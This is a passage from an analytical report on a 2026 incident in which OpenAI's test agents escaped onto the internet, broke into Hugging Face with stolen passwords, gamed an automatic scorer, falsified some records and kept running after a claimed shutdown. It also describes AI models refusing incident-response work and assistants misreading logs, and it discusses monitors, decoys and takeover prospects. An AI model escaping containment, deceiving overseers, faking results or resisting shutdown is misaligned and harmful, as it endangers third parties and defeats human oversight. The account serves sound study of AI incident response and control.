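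The response on 5 July was much stronger. OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared password the agents had been using and told the store's maker about the weakness. But it treated the incident as a security hole, and its incident response leaders didn't realise what the message board meant. It also left in place the impossible tasks that had led agents to look for gaps. Testing resumed on 7 July, and shortly after midnight on 8 July the agents were back on the internet by a different route.

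OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. Staff saw the behaviour but underrated it, a failure of judgement that better alarms alone wouldn't fix. Noticing was therefore not the worst of the four delays that slow any defence in this case.

Hugging Face had no such warning and did better. The company uses language models to pick out real threats from its many daily security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits them with spotting this one. The agents first extracted confidential data early on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut them off on the Monday. It then changed its system so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

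Luck may have helped the defenders too. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, including all those METR identified as leading the attack. METR doesn't know why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, both because of these stoppages and because the agents had found little there that helped them with the scorer. We can't say how far they would have got if their leaders had kept running through Monday.

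### A week to identify the attacker

When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model the system used or who was running it. It thought the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards broken, or one that anyone can download. The next day OpenAI, worried about its own data, wrote to Hugging Face.

The companies identified the attacker by accident. On 19 July an alert warned OpenAI about agents that were attacking its own systems. While cleaning up, its staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had used them. This is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible, as Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's investigators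 had also come across the address of OpenAI's software store. Each company held part of the evidence, and neither could identify the attacker until they compared notes.

Identifying the source took about a week from the time Hugging Face shut the agents out. RAND's designers had made up the same interval for the Robot Insurgency exercise. The two companies cooperated and had no need for secrecy, so governments with something to hide might take longer.

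A wrong guess about the model's origin could have been dangerous. Schneier, a security expert, thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. For a week, nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled out that it had.

### When the defenders' AI refused to help

Hugging Face used AI to analyze the record of the agents' actions, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. The first models it tried refused much of the work because their safeguards block requests that contain real attack commands, and an investigator has to submit thousands of these. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", and switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

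Safeguards also hindered METR's investigators when they used GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI, until the company gave them a version without them. This puts defenders at a disadvantage. OpenAI had removed the safeguards from its agents for the test, and a misaligned AI might have none, while the people responding to it would have to ask a company's permission first. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and to test it before an emergency, but it doesn't conclude that companies should drop the safeguards.

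The help was also less reliable than Hugging Face's account suggests. The three researchers from METR and Redwood had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words long, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI. Their AI assistants once overlooked a large part of the data and once invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One reported that an agent had used stolen passwords to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's software under an innocent description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

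GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught any. The investigators still judged that without AI they couldn't have done the work in the six days they had. Future defenders will probably also have to choose between an analysis they can't fully trust and one that arrives too late.

### A portal and a maintainer

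Two other incidents show how much defenders' responses can vary. In the first, OpenAI's agents gained access in June 2026 to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it in September. This could have gone badly even if the people who ran the portal were quick to decide and act, because they didn't know about the access.

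In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported on agents that had misbehaved on the live internet during its cyber testing. Malicious code reached a human maintainer, one of the people who approve changes to a piece of software, who rejected it. The maintainer didn't need to know that an AI had written the code or what the AI's goal was. Changes took effect only if a person accepted them, so doing nothing was safe, whereas at the portal it left the agents' access undiscovered.

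Defenders therefore do best where an AI needs a person's approval. That advantage shrinks as companies let AIs approve each other's work, and it depends on human reviewers continuing to read what they approve.

Defenders can also set traps, such as fake passwords or servers. In one security vendor's tests, these decoys fooled AI agents more often than they fooled human hackers. The vendor has products to sell, and an agent that expects decoys might do better, but the results are consistent with the behaviour of agents that spent days on a check that didn't exist. OpenAI now plans to add tripwires of this kind to its research systems.

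### How much carries over to a takeover

We should expect AIs to become skilled at hacking before the other parts of a takeover, because hacking gives such fast feedback. The agents' success at Hugging Face doesn't show that they could win over officials, run power stations or predict what an army would do. They made one sustained attempt to understand an organisation from the outside, when they tried to work out how the test was scored, and they got it wrong.

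The agents also didn't need to keep control of any computers. They were trying to pass a test and could leave once they had what they needed. An AI attempting a takeover would have to keep control of computers after defenders detected it, and Hugging Face removed these agents within days of detecting them.

The agents were more restrained than a hostile AI would be. An engineer at Hugging Face told Forlini that the agent made every destructive request to the company's cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. OpenAI found many attempts to deceive the automatic scorer but little sign that the agents tried to deceive people. The agents wrote their plans openly in their reasoning, apparently assuming that the scorer wouldn't read it. Much of what we know about the attack comes from records that an AI hiding something from humans would have tried to destroy. In at least 7% of the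 records METR examined, the agents had made small falsifications to test a method of faking their actions. In a takeover attempt, they might have used that method to give METR a false account of what they did.

OpenAI argues that its ordinary products are much safer than these agents. In the company's own preliminary experiments, the tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold when it repeated the test with the instructions and tools its customers get. But the result also suggests that the most dangerous AIs may be the ones companies use internally, without the protections in the products they sell.

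Human defenders' experience seems to have carried over fairly well. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* finds that the attacker's speed and independence were new, but its moves were familiar. A security team that knows how human hackers work would have recognised most of them, but would have had to keep up with 160 actions an hour. This counts against the assumption that half the defenders' strength would be useless against an AI, at least in cybersecurity.

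However, we can't estimate how often such agents succeed from one break-in, because nobody has counted their failed attempts or the intrusions that went unnoticed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents worked against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. None was a takeover attempt, and the count includes only incidents that people noticed.

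### What the institutions changed

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its passwords and reported the attack to law enforcement. Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the American law against computer intrusion, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet. A reader replied that the law requires proof of intent and that OpenAI looked reckless at most.

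OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disconnected its research machines from most of the internet. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down every use of the research model and its relatives. On 29 July they found another version still running. This is a small example of how hard it is to be sure that an AI has been shut down, even for the company that made it and controls the computers it runs on.

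OpenAI's longer-term plan mainly addresses the delay in deciding. Automatic monitors will read the agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes of anything worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. This reverses the decision of 27 June, when uncertainty counted as a reason to carry on. The two limits add up to an hour, much less than the 13 hours the agents took to gain control at Hugging Face.

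OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the estimate comes from replaying an attack it already understood, and the next one will probably look different. Monitoring also works best on agents that reason openly, and later models may learn from the published investigations how people read that reasoning.

Outsiders have checked only part of this. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered what the agents did from 26 June to 13 July. It left out how staff responded, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the planned changes will work. OpenAI could also remove unpublished information from METR's text, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The day before it made this agreement, METR called for independent investigators to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with the ability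 to run the models involved. In this case, OpenAI had encrypted the main model and locked it away from its own researchers too. That was a sensible way to contain the model, but it also kept METR from running it or experimenting on a saved copy.

The Medicare case suggests that the new urgency didn't extend to informing victims. OpenAI's plan, published on 26 August, included clearer rules about who decides when to notify the people affected, but the Australian government heard nothing until September.

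OpenAI also slowed down only for a while. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that it had paused some training of its latest models in response to the attack. A few days before that report, OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rates as a critical cybersecurity risk. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), one of the METR and Redwood investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one people get.
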